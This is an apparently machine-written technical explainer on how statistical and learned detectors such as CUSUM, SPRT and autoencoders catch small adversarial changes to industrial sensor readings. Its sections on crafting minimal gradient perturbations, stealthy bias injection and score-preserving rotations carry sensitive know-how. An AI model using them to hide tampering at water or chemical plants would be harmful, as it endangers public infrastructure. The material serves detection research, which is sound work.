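# Detecting small adversarial perturbations in sensor data with CUSUM, sequential tests and autoencoders

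## Background: sensor streams, residuals and alarms

Anomaly detection in sensor data is the automatic search for readings that do not fit the normal behaviour of a machine or plant. In waterworks, power grids and chemical plants, sensors measure quantities such as levels, flows and pressures, and controllers respond with actions such as opening valves or starting pumps. A false reading can therefore cause a controller to push the process in the wrong direction. Process industries have used statistical detectors for decades to catch faults such as a drifting sensor or a sticking valve, and security researchers now test similar detectors against deliberate tampering.

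### From a reading to an alarm

A sensor named LIT101 measures the water level in the first tank of a small treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) records that level once a second for 11 days, along with 50 other sensor and actuator values. The tank fills and empties all day, so the same level can be normal while an inlet valve is open and abnormal while a pump is drawing the tank down. A detector therefore needs to compare each reading with an expected value.

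There are two common ways to get one. A predictor takes recent readings and control commands and computes what the next reading should be. A reconstruction model takes the current readings from all sensors, compresses them and rebuilds them from the compressed form; the usual example is an autoencoder, a neural network trained to do this on normal data. Either way the detector ends up with a measured value y(t) and an expected value ŷ(t), and the difference between them is the residual:

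r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical version, in which a linear model runs alongside the plant and corrects its estimate with each new measurement. If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, the residuals have zero mean and a fixed covariance Σ. An attack on the sensors moves the mean of the residuals away from zero.

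The detector then computes a score from the residual and compares it with a threshold τ. For one sensor, the score can be the absolute value of the residual. Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the example of a tank whose model predicts 60 cm while the sensor reports 70 cm. The residual of 10 cm exceeds the threshold of 5 cm, so the detector raises an alarm. If the sensor had reported 64 cm, the residual of 4 cm would not have raised an alarm.

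With many sensors, the score has to combine residuals measured in different units, such as centimetres, litres per minute and degrees. The chi-squared detector uses rᵀΣ⁻¹r, which scales the residuals by their normal variation and accounts for correlations between sensors. *PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026), a system in which a language model writes the residual formulas for a water network, instead standardises each residual by its median and typical spread on normal data. It averages the residual's size over a short window and divides that average by a high quantile of its values in normal operation. A value of 1 then marks the edge of normal for every residual, and the largest value is the score.

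The threshold τ usually comes from normal data too, for example the value that only one normal score in a thousand exceeds. Lowering τ produces more false alarms, and raising it lets larger changes pass without an alarm. Scores also differ in memory. The chi-squared detector scores each sample alone, whereas other detectors add up residuals over a window or, like CUSUM, keep a running sum. Memory helps detect small changes because a residual of 4 cm is unremarkable once but very odd if it recurs in the same direction every second for an hour.

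### Counting right and wrong alarms

A false alarm is an alarm on a normal reading. A missed detection is an altered reading that raises none. Suppose a sensor delivers 10,000 readings, a little under three hours' worth at one a second, and an attacker has altered 100 of them. An invented detector might produce these counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Altered readings (100) | 60 true positives | 40 missed detections |
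| Normal readings (9,900) | 99 false alarms | 9,801 true negatives |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of altered readings that raise an alarm, here 60%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 60 out of 159, or 38%. The false positive rate is the share of normal readings that raise an alarm, here 1%. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.46 here. Accuracy is the share of all readings that the detector classifies correctly, here 98.6%.

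A detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.0%, which is higher than that last figure. *Developing a Transferable Federated Network Intrusion Detection System* (2025) gives the same warning about network traffic: if 90% of the data is benign, a classifier can reach 90% accuracy without detecting any attacks. Such a classifier would also score 88% on the data from the Singapore plant, in which Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) counted 395,298 normal and 54,621 attack samples in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2022), a review, still found studies that reported little besides accuracy.

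Precision can also be misleading, because it depends on how common attacks are in the test data. If attacks made up 12.14% of samples, as in the Singapore plant's data, the invented detector's precision would rise from 38% to 89%, even though its recall would still be 60% and its false positive rate 1%. A working plant presumably spends far less of its time under attack than a benchmark does, so benchmark figures probably overstate the precision a detector would have in use.

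Each of these measures is calculated at a single threshold τ. Lowering τ step by step and plotting recall against the false positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly drawn altered reading scores higher than a randomly drawn normal one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, found chance performance on a real test facility with a detector that scores how fast each channel is changing. Its AUC against constant offsets was 0.500, because a constant offset does not change the differences between consecutive readings. Against sensors frozen at a fixed value, the AUC fell below chance, to about 0.44, because a frozen sensor varies less than a healthy, noisy one.

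The AUC averages over thresholds that no operator would choose, including those that would sound the alarm all day. Blakely therefore reports recall at a false-positive budget, the share of normal samples on which the detector may alarm, and set that budget before seeing any results. This recall counts readings rather than attacks. A detector that flags only the first minute of a ten-hour attack has detected the attack, but its recall is close to zero. Detection delay is harder to infer from any of these metrics. In *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies, most of them surveys, that together cover 83 industrial datasets. They found none that reported streaming evaluation, in which a detector judges readings as they arrive.

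### Changes chosen against a model

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to an input to alter the output of a model or detector. Here x denotes the readings and δ the change. The attacker looks for the δ that moves the output furthest in the desired direction while keeping its size within a perturbation budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The norm ‖·‖ is the measure of size, which may be the largest change on any one sensor or a total over all of them. The search usually relies on the model's gradients, which give the direction in which the output changes fastest. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits two groups with independently finding an effective gradient method in 2013. In image classification, the resulting changes can be too small for a person to notice. For sensor data, the main concern is concealment, in which a perturbation makes anomalous readings look normal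 to the detector.

How well an attacker can do this depends on what the attacker knows. In NIST's definition, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box access falls between the two. Writers on industrial plants use these terms somewhat differently. For Wang and colleagues, a black-box attacker does not know the model but may have some or all of its training data and know which sensors feed it, so a "black-box" result on plant data can involve a rather well-informed attacker.

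Wang and colleagues leave white-box attacks out of their survey because they consider it extremely rare in practice for an attacker to have full knowledge. Anand and colleagues assume full knowledge for most of their review because it supplies a worst-case benchmark. Both choices are reasonable, but a white-box experiment tests how badly a detector can fail, while a black-box experiment estimates how badly it fails against a particular, weaker attacker.

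### The data behind the experiments

Most experiments on learned detectors use a handful of public datasets. The best known is SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), which contains LIT101. It was recorded at a scaled-down but working plant that filters five gallons of water a minute in six stages. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) counts 51 channels in SWaT, made up of 24 continuous sensors and 27 actuator states. Goh and colleagues ran the plant normally for seven days, then for four days with 36 attacks. Most of the attacks targeted a single point of the plant and lasted from a few minutes to an hour. SUTD's own page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, lists 41 attacks, so papers that quote different totals may well be using the same dataset.

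*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) reports that the baselines of SWaT's chemical sensors shift by as much as 18 standard deviations between records, and it excludes those sensors from its experiments. A detector that includes them can produce large residuals during the attack days for reasons unrelated to the attacks.

WADI (Water Distribution) is a neighbouring testbed that can receive treated water from SWaT. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page lists 14 days of normal operation, 15 attacks over two days, and 123 sensors and actuators. In 2019 the university removed readings from periods when the plant had been unstable, so results on the two versions are hard to compare. Attacks are rarer in WADI than in SWaT, making up 5.78% of the test samples according to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026). Both testbeds recorded a value every second,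 but *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) describes downsampling by a factor of ten as standard practice, so one sample in a published result often represents ten seconds.

BATADAL is a simulated dataset from a 2017 competition. Taormina, Galelli and colleagues (2018), in *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms*, modelled C-Town, a network based on a real medium-sized water system with seven tanks and 11 pumps, and released hourly values of 43 variables. One record covers a simulated year without attacks, and two others contain seven attacks each. In several of these attacks, the simulated attacker crudely conceals the changes by adding an offset to the reported readings or replaying values from the same hour one or two days earlier.

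The competition's score averages a term for detection speed with the mean of the true positive and true negative rates. The organisers weighted it towards catching attacks because they judged a missed attack worse than a false alarm. A detector that never alarms gets 0.25, and one that always alarms gets 0.75. When Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues ran standard detectors on the test attacks in 2026, an autoencoder scored 0.776. Principal component analysis (PCA), which rebuilds the readings from the few directions in which normal data vary most, scored 0.784. Both scores are barely above that of a detector that always alarms.

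The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes its five main units, including a reactor, a condenser and a compressor, which turn four gaseous reactants into two liquid products. The plant has 41 measurements and 12 manipulated variables. Some papers count 52 channels instead of 53 because one manipulated variable is constant. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) lists the process's 21 standard faults, which include sudden steps, random variation, a slow drift in reaction kinetics and sticking valves.

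*An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) uses a version in which a test run normally lasts 48 simulated hours, with a reading every three minutes, and the fault begins after eight hours. Five-sixths of such a run is faulty, so a detector that always alarms would score 83% accuracy. The standard faults involve no attacker, so security studies have to add their own disturbances.

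### When the change is chosen to be small

None of these records contains a perturbation computed from a detector's gradients. Learned detectors already perform poorly on the cruder concealment in BATADAL. In tests by Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues, the autoencoder had 88% precision but only 33% recall on the test attacks, and PCA did about the same. On the four attacks concealed with replayed or offset readings, none of the six standard detectors kept its alarm on for more than 36% of any attack's duration.

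They explain that daily demand and pump switching cause most of the variation in a water network, so a moderate offset is small by comparison and leaves only a small reconstruction error. Their own detector checks narrower relations, such as the pressure a pump adds at a given flow, and reached 87% recall on the same test data. The readings therefore contained plenty of evidence of the tampering, but the standard scores diluted it.

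A valve sticks regardless of which residuals the detector weighs heavily, and an attacker who replays an hour of data is guessing that it will pass. Blakely tested disturbances built to stay inside each channel's admissible range, but did not optimise them against any detector, and describes an adversary who does so as stronger. Anand and colleagues define this stronger adversary's goal exactly, calling an attack stealthy if the score never exceeds τ. It remains open how large a stealthy change can be and how long it can last. The answer depends on how far a small perturbation shifts a model's output and how much statistical evidence it leaves in the residuals, two quantities that need not increase together.

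## What a minimal perturbation is, and why it moves a model more than a test

An attacker who wants a small perturbation can pose the search in two ways. In the minimum-norm problem, the attacker fixes the effect and looks for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that the output for x + δ differs from the output for x

In the fixed-budget problem, the attacker fixes the size and looks for the largest effect:

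maximise J(x + δ) such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here J is a loss, a number that grows as the output moves the way the attacker wants. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of search methods, points out that gradient descent cannot solve the minimum-norm problem directly. The condition that the output must differ is either met or not, so it has no gradient to follow.

The model's output for a reading withstands a budget of ε exactly when the smallest perturbation that changes it is larger than ε. Solving the minimum-norm problem for every reading in a test set therefore gives the share of outputs that withstand each budget. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) use this in *HO-FMN* to report robustness as a curve over budgets. A fixed-budget experiment gives one point on that curve.

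### Following the gradient

For a small change, the loss rises by roughly Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of J with respect to sensor i. If each sensor may change by at most ε, every term in the sum is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The result is the gradient-sign step, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

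δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

They need only a linear model to explain why it works. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, the step moves the output by εmn, while no single input changes by more than ε. The many tiny changes add up because they all push the output the same way. For logistic regression, the step is the exact solution of the fixed-budget problem. A logistic model's error rate in telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% after a step of 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.

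In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones:

δₖ₊₁ = Π[δₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x + δₖ))]

The step size is α, and Π moves the result back to the nearest point inside the budget. When the budget applies to each sensor separately, Π clips every δᵢ to the range from −ε to ε. Wang and colleagues explain that PGD also starts from a random point, which makes it stronger than simply repeating the gradient-sign step.

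PGD searches only near its starting point, so a failed search does not prove that the model is safe. Accuracy measured under PGD is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the worst permitted perturbation. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) warns that a failed search can be mistaken for robustness when a model is tested at a single ε.

### What counts as small on a sensor

The maximum norm limits the largest change on any one sensor. It suits sensor data when each channel has its own noise level, but the channels need scaling first, because a change of 0.3 centimetres is not comparable to a change of 0.3 bar. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, set their perturbation limits from measured noise. They studied a neural network at CERN that reads two beam-loss monitors and classifies whether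 a crystal is correctly aligned with the beam.

Beam fluctuations affect both monitors together, while electronic noise affects each one alone. Fink and colleagues therefore allowed perturbations with a shared component of up to 0.10 of each channel's standard deviation in the window, plus an independent component of up to 0.02. Within that budget, PGD cut accuracy on 296 test windows from 93.9% to 79.4%. Doubling the budget cut it to 39.2%. Even the doubled budget is small, at less than a quarter of a standard deviation, but the network takes in up to 630 time steps from each of the two channels, so a perturbation can change up to 1,260 numbers.

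The Euclidean norm, √(Σδᵢ²), limits the perturbation's total size instead, so it allows a large change on one sensor or small changes on many. When the noise is independent and equally large on every sensor, the square of this norm is the amount by which the perturbation raises the expected sum of squared residuals.

A third measure counts the altered sensors and puts no limit on the size of each change, which suits an attacker who completely controls a few data streams. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2020) used this count in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, where they tried to conceal the recorded attacks in SWaT from a recurrent neural network that predicts the next readings. They had to alter 2.87 of 12 sensors on average, or 3.74 of 26 channels when the detector also monitored discrete actuator states. They describe the changes as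 visible, unlike the imperceptible ones in image research, so "minimal" here refers to the number of sensors altered.

Actuators restrict the search because a pump is either on or off, so gradient steps cannot change its state gradually. Zizzo and colleagues kept the discrete values fixed while they optimised the continuous ones. They also tested replay of earlier normal data as a baseline. When replay could alter only the continuous sensors, it concealed just two attacks, because the replayed readings disagreed with the actuator states.

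Physical limits further narrow the choice of perturbation. A tank level has to stay between empty and full, so the search must clip the altered reading to a valid range, as image methods clip pixel values. Sensors also constrain one another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a controller's value is the sum of two sensor readings, so raising one reading without raising the controller's value breaks the sum and may trigger an alarm. Under relations of this kind, the perturbation δ must satisfy Cδ = 0 for some matrix C, and each independent row of C removes one direction in which the attacker can change the readings.

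Experiments that ignore such constraints can exaggerate the danger. The CERN network receives each window rescaled to zero mean and unit spread. When Fink and colleagues ran PGD on the rescaled data with one uniform budget and no other constraints, accuracy appeared to drop to 9.5%. When they checked the same perturbations against the real preprocessing and the permitted noise, accuracy was 76.7%. Most of the apparent successes were perturbations that the monitors could not have produced or that no longer changed the classification.

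### Misleading a model, concealing an anomaly, raising false alarms

Papers often use "evasion" for several different aims, and how much the attacker must change the data depends heavily on the aim.

An attacker may want to mislead a downstream model, such as a forecaster or controller, while a separate detector monitors the readings it uses. The attacker then maximises the change in the model's output while keeping the detector's score at or below τ. Because the readings start out normal, the attacker only has to hide the perturbation. In *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Dong and Teixeira (2026) state the minimum-size version for linear systems, which is to find the least detectable sensor bias among those with a prescribed impact. They measure detectability by the KL divergence, the expected log-likelihood ratio between altered and normal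 data, and design the plant's state estimator to make that worst case as detectable as possible. In *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026), the attacker instead balances effect against detectability in a single objective.

Concealment starts from readings that are already anomalous. In the tank example, the residual is 10 cm and the threshold is 5 cm, so any successful perturbation has to reduce the residual by at least 5 cm. The attacker can either change the anomalous sensor's reading by that amount or alter other sensors so that the model's prediction moves towards the anomalous reading. Wang and colleagues continue the example with a change to a second sensor that reduces the residual to 3 cm, which means that the prediction has moved by 7 cm.

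The smallest change to the other sensors that can hide the anomaly depends on how sensitive the predictor is to them. If the prediction moves by at most K centimetres per unit of change in those sensors, the attacker needs a change of at least 7/K units. When K is large, a small change can hide the anomaly, but a predictor that sensitive will also pass ordinary noise into its predictions. A larger anomaly requires a larger change, and Wang and colleagues note that if the anomaly is large enough, there may be no suitable perturbation. The SWaT results of Zizzo and colleagues are consistent with this. Hiding attacks that had raised alarms on six or more sensors required altering 5.63 sensors on average, compared with 1.4 for the other attacks.

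Newer detectors may be open to more indirect attacks. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) examines graph neural networks, which score each sensor partly from its neighbours' readings. A subtle change at one sensor can therefore alter whether another is flagged. This can make the change on any given sensor smaller, but the residual still has to fall below the threshold.

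To provoke a false alarm, an attacker must instead push the score of normal readings above τ. The score has to rise by τ minus its current value. This gap can be close to zero, because when one normal score in a thousand exceeds the threshold, many others fall just below it. *ARTA* (2026), a method for training more robust detectors, targets short, localised disturbances that change the anomaly score out of proportion to their extent. Wang and colleagues classify attacks that make a model useless by causing too many errors as attacks on availability, and found that most research had concentrated on attacks that produce specific wrong outputs.

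A small change is therefore most plausible when the attacker wants to mislead a downstream model or push a borderline reading over the threshold. The CERN experiment aimed to mislead a model, so its budget of 0.12 standard deviations does not show how large a change would be needed to hide an overflowing tank.

### A hundred sensors

A perturbation can change a model's output a lot while barely changing a detector's statistic. Suppose 100 independent sensors each report their deviation xᵢ from the expected value, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. A downstream model computes Σwᵢxᵢ, where each weight wᵢ is +1 or −1. An attacker wants to raise the output and can change each reading by at most ε = 0.3 (a maximum-norm limit).

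The gradient of the output is w, so the gradient-sign step adds 0.3 to each sensor with a positive weight and subtracts 0.3 from each with a negative weight. Each change raises the output by 0.3, for a total rise of 30. In normal operation, the independent noise terms partly cancel, and the output has a standard deviation of √100 = 10.

The detector sums the squared deviations, which gives the chi-squared score for independent unit noise. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean 100 and standard deviation √200 ≈ 14.1. The perturbation raises the mean of the sum by 100 × 0.3² = 9.

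| Quantity | Normal mean | Normal spread | Shift | Shift in spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output, Σwᵢxᵢ | 0 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Sum of squares, Σxᵢ² | 100 | 14.1 | 9 | 0.64 |
| Test along the known direction, Σwᵢxᵢ/10 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the sum of squares would flag about 5% of the altered samples. A defender who knew the direction w could use the test in the last row, which would flag about 75%. The data therefore contain enough evidence to detect the change, but the sum of squares loses most of it because it treats all directions alike.

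If the signs were random instead of chosen by the attacker, changes of ±0.3 would still raise the sum of squares by 9 on average, but they would typically move the model's output by only 3, a tenth as far. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about zero-mean noise, whose expected dot product with any fixed set of weights is zero.

The gap arises because the defender doesn't know the perturbation's direction, and a perturbation of 100 sensors can point in a huge number of directions. If the perturbation were known, the best test would move by at least as many standard deviations as the model's output does, for any linear model in Gaussian noise. *Minimax Euclidean Separation Rates for Testing Convex Hypotheses in ℝᵈ* (Blanchard, Carpentier and Gutzeit, 2017) quantifies the general effect of not knowing the direction. When a defender averages n samples from d sensors, the smallest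 reliably detectable shift is proportional to d^(1/4)/√n if the direction is unknown, compared with 1/√n if only one direction matters. For 100 sensors the ratio is 100^(1/4), or about 3.2, apart from constants.

A defender who has a model of the likely attack can recover part of the loss. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* contrasts chi-squared detectors with likelihood-based ones, which measure detectability more informatively because they use the full distribution of the residuals over time.

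The perturbation also becomes easier to detect over time. Over N altered samples, the total sum of squares rises by 9N while its standard deviation grows only to 14.1√N, so the shift is 0.64√N standard deviations. It reaches 3 standard deviations after about 22 samples, or 22 seconds at one sample a second. If the perturbation stays constant, averaging each sensor over time before squaring reduces this to about five samples. CUSUM also accumulates evidence across samples.

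### When more samples stop helping

The figure of 22 samples assumes that the noise is white (independent across sensors and samples) and that the defender knows the noise level exactly. Real residuals seldom meet either condition.

Correlation between sensors makes the sum of squares more variable. If every pair of the 100 sensors had a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the sum would rise from 14.1 to about 44.5, and the same test would need about 220 samples instead of 22. A chi-squared detector can correct for this by using the covariance matrix Σ, if its estimate of Σ is right. Correlation over time also increases the number of samples needed, because each new sample partly repeats the previous one. If the sensors were independent but consecutive noise values had a correlation of 0.9, the test would need about 210 samples.

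Known correlation only slows detection, but uncertainty about the noise level can prevent it. Suppose the defender knows the noise variance only to within a factor ρ in either direction. Normal data with the highest possible noise then have a mean sum of squares of 100ρ, and altered data with the lowest possible noise have a mean of 100/ρ + 9. These means are equal when ρ − 1/ρ = 0.09, which gives ρ ≈ 1.046. An error of 2.3% in the standard deviation of the noise is enough to hide the perturbation from this test, however many samples the defender collects.

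*BCI-Walls* (2022) applies the same formula to electrical recordings of the brain, where no amount of averaging can make a signal detectable below a critical signal-to-noise ratio. Radio engineers call this ratio the SNR wall. In the simulations in *Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio* (2008), the signal had a hundredth of the noise's power. Increasing the number of samples from 40,000 to 180,000 improved detection when the noise power was known exactly, but made almost no difference when it was uncertain.

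Some perturbations are impossible to distinguish from extra noise. *Adaptive estimation of the sparsity in the Gaussian vector model* (2017) explains that adding independent Gaussian values to low-noise data produces exactly the distribution of noisier normal data. Changes of exactly ±0.3 are not Gaussian, so a statistic based on fourth powers could in principle detect them even if their signs varied at random. In the example, it would need roughly 12,000 samples instead of 22, and the noise itself would have to be closer to Gaussian than is plausible.

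Using correlations instead of noise power only partly avoids the problem. In *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing*, Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016) studied a radio detector that tolerates an unknown noise power because it compares the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. They proved that this detector also has an SNR wall when the correlation of the noise is uncertain.

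Errors in the predictor act much like extra noise. If the predictions for the 100 sensors were typically off by 0.3 standard deviations, the sum of squares would rise by 9, as it does under attack. Errors on plant data can be far larger, as the drifting chemical sensors in SWaT show, and Zizzo and colleagues left those sensors out of their detector too. More samples would strengthen the evidence that something had changed, but would not distinguish an attack from a seasonal change.

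### Signs that change with the input

Averaging each sensor over time works in the example because the model is linear. Its gradient is always w, so the perturbation shifts each sensor by 0.3 in the same direction on every sample. After 100 samples, the average of a single sensor would be off by 3 standard errors.

A neural network's gradient depends on the current readings, so its signs can change from one sample to the next. If the sign for a sensor is positive in a share p of the samples, the mean shift in that sensor is ε(2p − 1). At p = 0.6 the shift is only 0.06, and it takes 2,500 samples to reach 3 standard errors. At p = 0.5 the mean doesn't shift. The sum of squares still rises by 9 if the signs are independent of the noise, so the defender has to rely on the 22-sample test, despite everything that can weaken it.

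Preprocessing can force the signs to vary. The CERN network subtracts each channel's mean within every window, so adding a constant to the whole channel doesn't change the output. The gradient values across the window must therefore sum to zero, and a gradient-sign perturbation has to raise some readings and lower others. Such a perturbation can still mislead the model over many windows. Fink and colleagues optimised a single perturbation over 16 consecutive windows of one recording, and it changed the classification from the correct label, "channeling", to "partial well" in all of them.

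Hiding a perturbation from a predictor adds another complication, because the detector compares each altered reading with the previous prediction and also uses it as an input to the next. For one SWaT flow sensor, Zizzo and colleagues found that following the gradient increased the detection loss once they recomputed it with the altered readings as targets, while moving in the opposite direction reduced it.

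If the signs of the changes depend on the readings, they can even cancel the rise in the sum of squares. In the 100-sensor example, a typical sample's readings form a vector of length about 10, roughly at right angles to w. Rotating that vector by about 17.5 degrees towards w raises the model's output by the same 30 and leaves the sum of squares unchanged. The Euclidean size of the change is 3.03, barely more than the original 3, although a few sensors would exceed the limit of 0.3.

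*Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) develops this idea for sensor data that engineers use to design a controller. It proves that a change to the data preserves the paper's anomaly score exactly when it is a weighted rotation or reflection that stays fixed over time. In numerical experiments, such changes degraded the resulting controller, and large ones made the controlled system unstable. A large change can therefore leave the score unchanged. In the 100-sensor example, a second test on the model's output would still register a shift of 3 standard deviations.

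## CUSUM and the sequential probability ratio test: how small a shift stays hidden

In the hundred-sensor example, 22 samples were enough to reveal a perturbation that was easy to miss in a single sample, but this assumed that an analyst already had 22 altered samples to test. A detector on a running plant has to decide after every reading whether to raise an alarm, and an attack may begin at any time or never. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) handles the decision after each reading, and CUSUM extends it to attacks whose start time is unknown.

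### Wald's test

Abraham Wald developed the SPRT in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing. It chooses between two distributions that could have produced the samples, a normal one with density f₀ and an altered one with density f₁. Each new sample x contributes its log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ(x) = log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

This is positive when x is more likely under f₁ and negative when it is more likely under f₀. The test adds up the ratios and stops when the sum S crosses one of two limits:

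- if S ≥ log((1 − β)/α), it accepts f₁
- if S ≤ log(β/(1 − α)), it accepts f₀
- otherwise it takes another sample

Here α is the permitted probability of accepting f₁ when the data are normal, and β is the permitted probability of accepting f₀ when they are altered.

*Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) derives the limits as follows. Suppose the test accepts f₁ once the likelihood ratio reaches c. Every sequence of samples that ends this way is then at least c times as likely under f₁ as under f₀. Adding up the probabilities of all such sequences gives 1 − β ≥ cα, so c can be at most (1 − β)/α. The same reasoning gives the lower limit. The formulas are slightly inexact in practice because the sum usually jumps past a limit by some amount, called the overshoot, instead of landing on it.

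For sensor residuals, the simplest case is Gaussian noise whose mean shifts by μ. If μ is measured in noise units (standard deviations of the noise), the log-likelihood ratio is

ℓ(x) = μx − μ²/2 = μ(x − μ/2)

A residual therefore counts as evidence of the shift only if it exceeds half the shift. On average, each sample lowers the sum by μ²/2 when there is no shift and raises it by μ²/2 when there is one.

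This average is the KL divergence D(f₁‖f₀), the expected value of ℓ(x) when samples come from f₁. As *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains, the sum falls by D(f₀‖f₁) per sample on average before a change and rises by D(f₁‖f₀) afterwards. The two divergences can differ, but for a Gaussian mean shift both equal μ²/2. A shift of 1 noise unit therefore gives an average of 0.5 units of evidence per sample, while a shift of 0.1 gives 0.005 and needs about a hundred times as many samples to produce the same evidence.

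With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the limits on the sum are 4.50 and −2.29. For a shift of 1, and ignoring overshoot, the test needs about eight samples on average when the shift is present and between four and five when it is absent. A test with a fixed sample size needs 13 for the same error rates because it can't stop early when the evidence is clear.

### Restarting at zero

The SPRT stops once it reaches a decision, so it can miss a change that begins later. Maghsoodloo's notes include 35 hourly readings from a process with a target mean of 12 and a variance of 1.8, to be tested against a mean of 13 with the same error rates. An SPRT accepts the target mean at the eighth reading and stops, so it never uses the last five readings, which average 14.4.

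Continuing the sum without stopping doesn't solve the problem. The deviations from 12 add up to −8.1 by the thirtieth reading, and the five high readings raise the total only to 3.9. The limit by then is 25.6, because it rises by half the expected shift at every reading. Thirty hours of normal operation have built up so much evidence against a shift that the five high readings can't outweigh it.

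In 1954, E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge proposed a cumulative sum that avoids this. In its likelihood form, CUSUM resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + ℓ(xₜ)), with an alarm when Cₜ ≥ h

On Maghsoodloo's readings, a CUSUM that subtracts 0.5 from each deviation and has a threshold of 8.1 is at zero after the thirtieth reading. It then climbs to 9.5 over the last five readings and raises an alarm on the thirty-fifth.

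The CUSUM statistic is the largest log-likelihood ratio over all possible starting times for the change (Xie and Zhang, 2025, *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*). The detector in effect tests every starting time at once while storing only one number. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) describes the procedure as a repeated one-sided SPRT. Each run starts at zero and ends when the statistic either reaches h, which raises an alarm, or returns to zero, where the next run begins.

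The average time to an alarm is therefore the average length of a run divided by the probability that a run reaches h. If runs on normal data last three samples on average and one in a thousand reaches h, false alarms occur about every 3,000 samples.

Wald's argument then gives a safe threshold. Any sequence that reaches h is at least eʰ times as likely under f₁ as under f₀, so a run of normal data reaches h with probability at most e⁻ʰ. Each run lasts at least one sample, so the average time between false alarms is at least eʰ. Setting h = log γ therefore guarantees an average of at least γ samples between false alarms.

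### Slack, threshold and a worked run

Engineers usually write CUSUM in terms of the standardised residual z, which is the residual divided by the standard deviation of its noise. They keep two sums, one for upward shifts and one for downward shifts:

C⁺ₜ = max(0, C⁺ₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

C⁻ₜ = max(0, C⁻ₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k)

The detector raises an alarm when either sum reaches h. The slack k stops ordinary noise from accumulating. Dividing the Gaussian log-likelihood ratio by μ gives x − μ/2, so the slack for a shift of μ is μ/2. The likelihood threshold must also be divided by μ. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that a slack of μ/2 gives the shortest delay in detecting the chosen shift among all CUSUM charts with the same average time between false alarms. The default is usually k = 0.5, which suits a shift of one noise unit.

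With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a shift of 1.5 adds 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 per sample on average, so the upper sum reaches the threshold after about four samples. A shift of 0.4 adds −0.1 per sample on average, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. The table shows both cases with the same ten invented noise values, whose mean is zero.

| Sample | Noise | Upper sum, shift of 1.5 | Upper sum, shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
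| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 4.2 (alarm) | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | | 1.0 |
| 6 | −1.2 | | 0 |
| 7 | 0.2 | | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.9 | | 0.9 |
| 9 | −0.5 | | 0.3 |
| 10 | −0.2 | | 0 |

CUSUM can still detect the smaller shift, because noise can carry the sum to the threshold, and the shift makes this more likely. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, and JMP, a statistics software company, both give average run lengths for the slightly higher threshold h = 5. Both compare CUSUM with a Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm whenever a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the mean.

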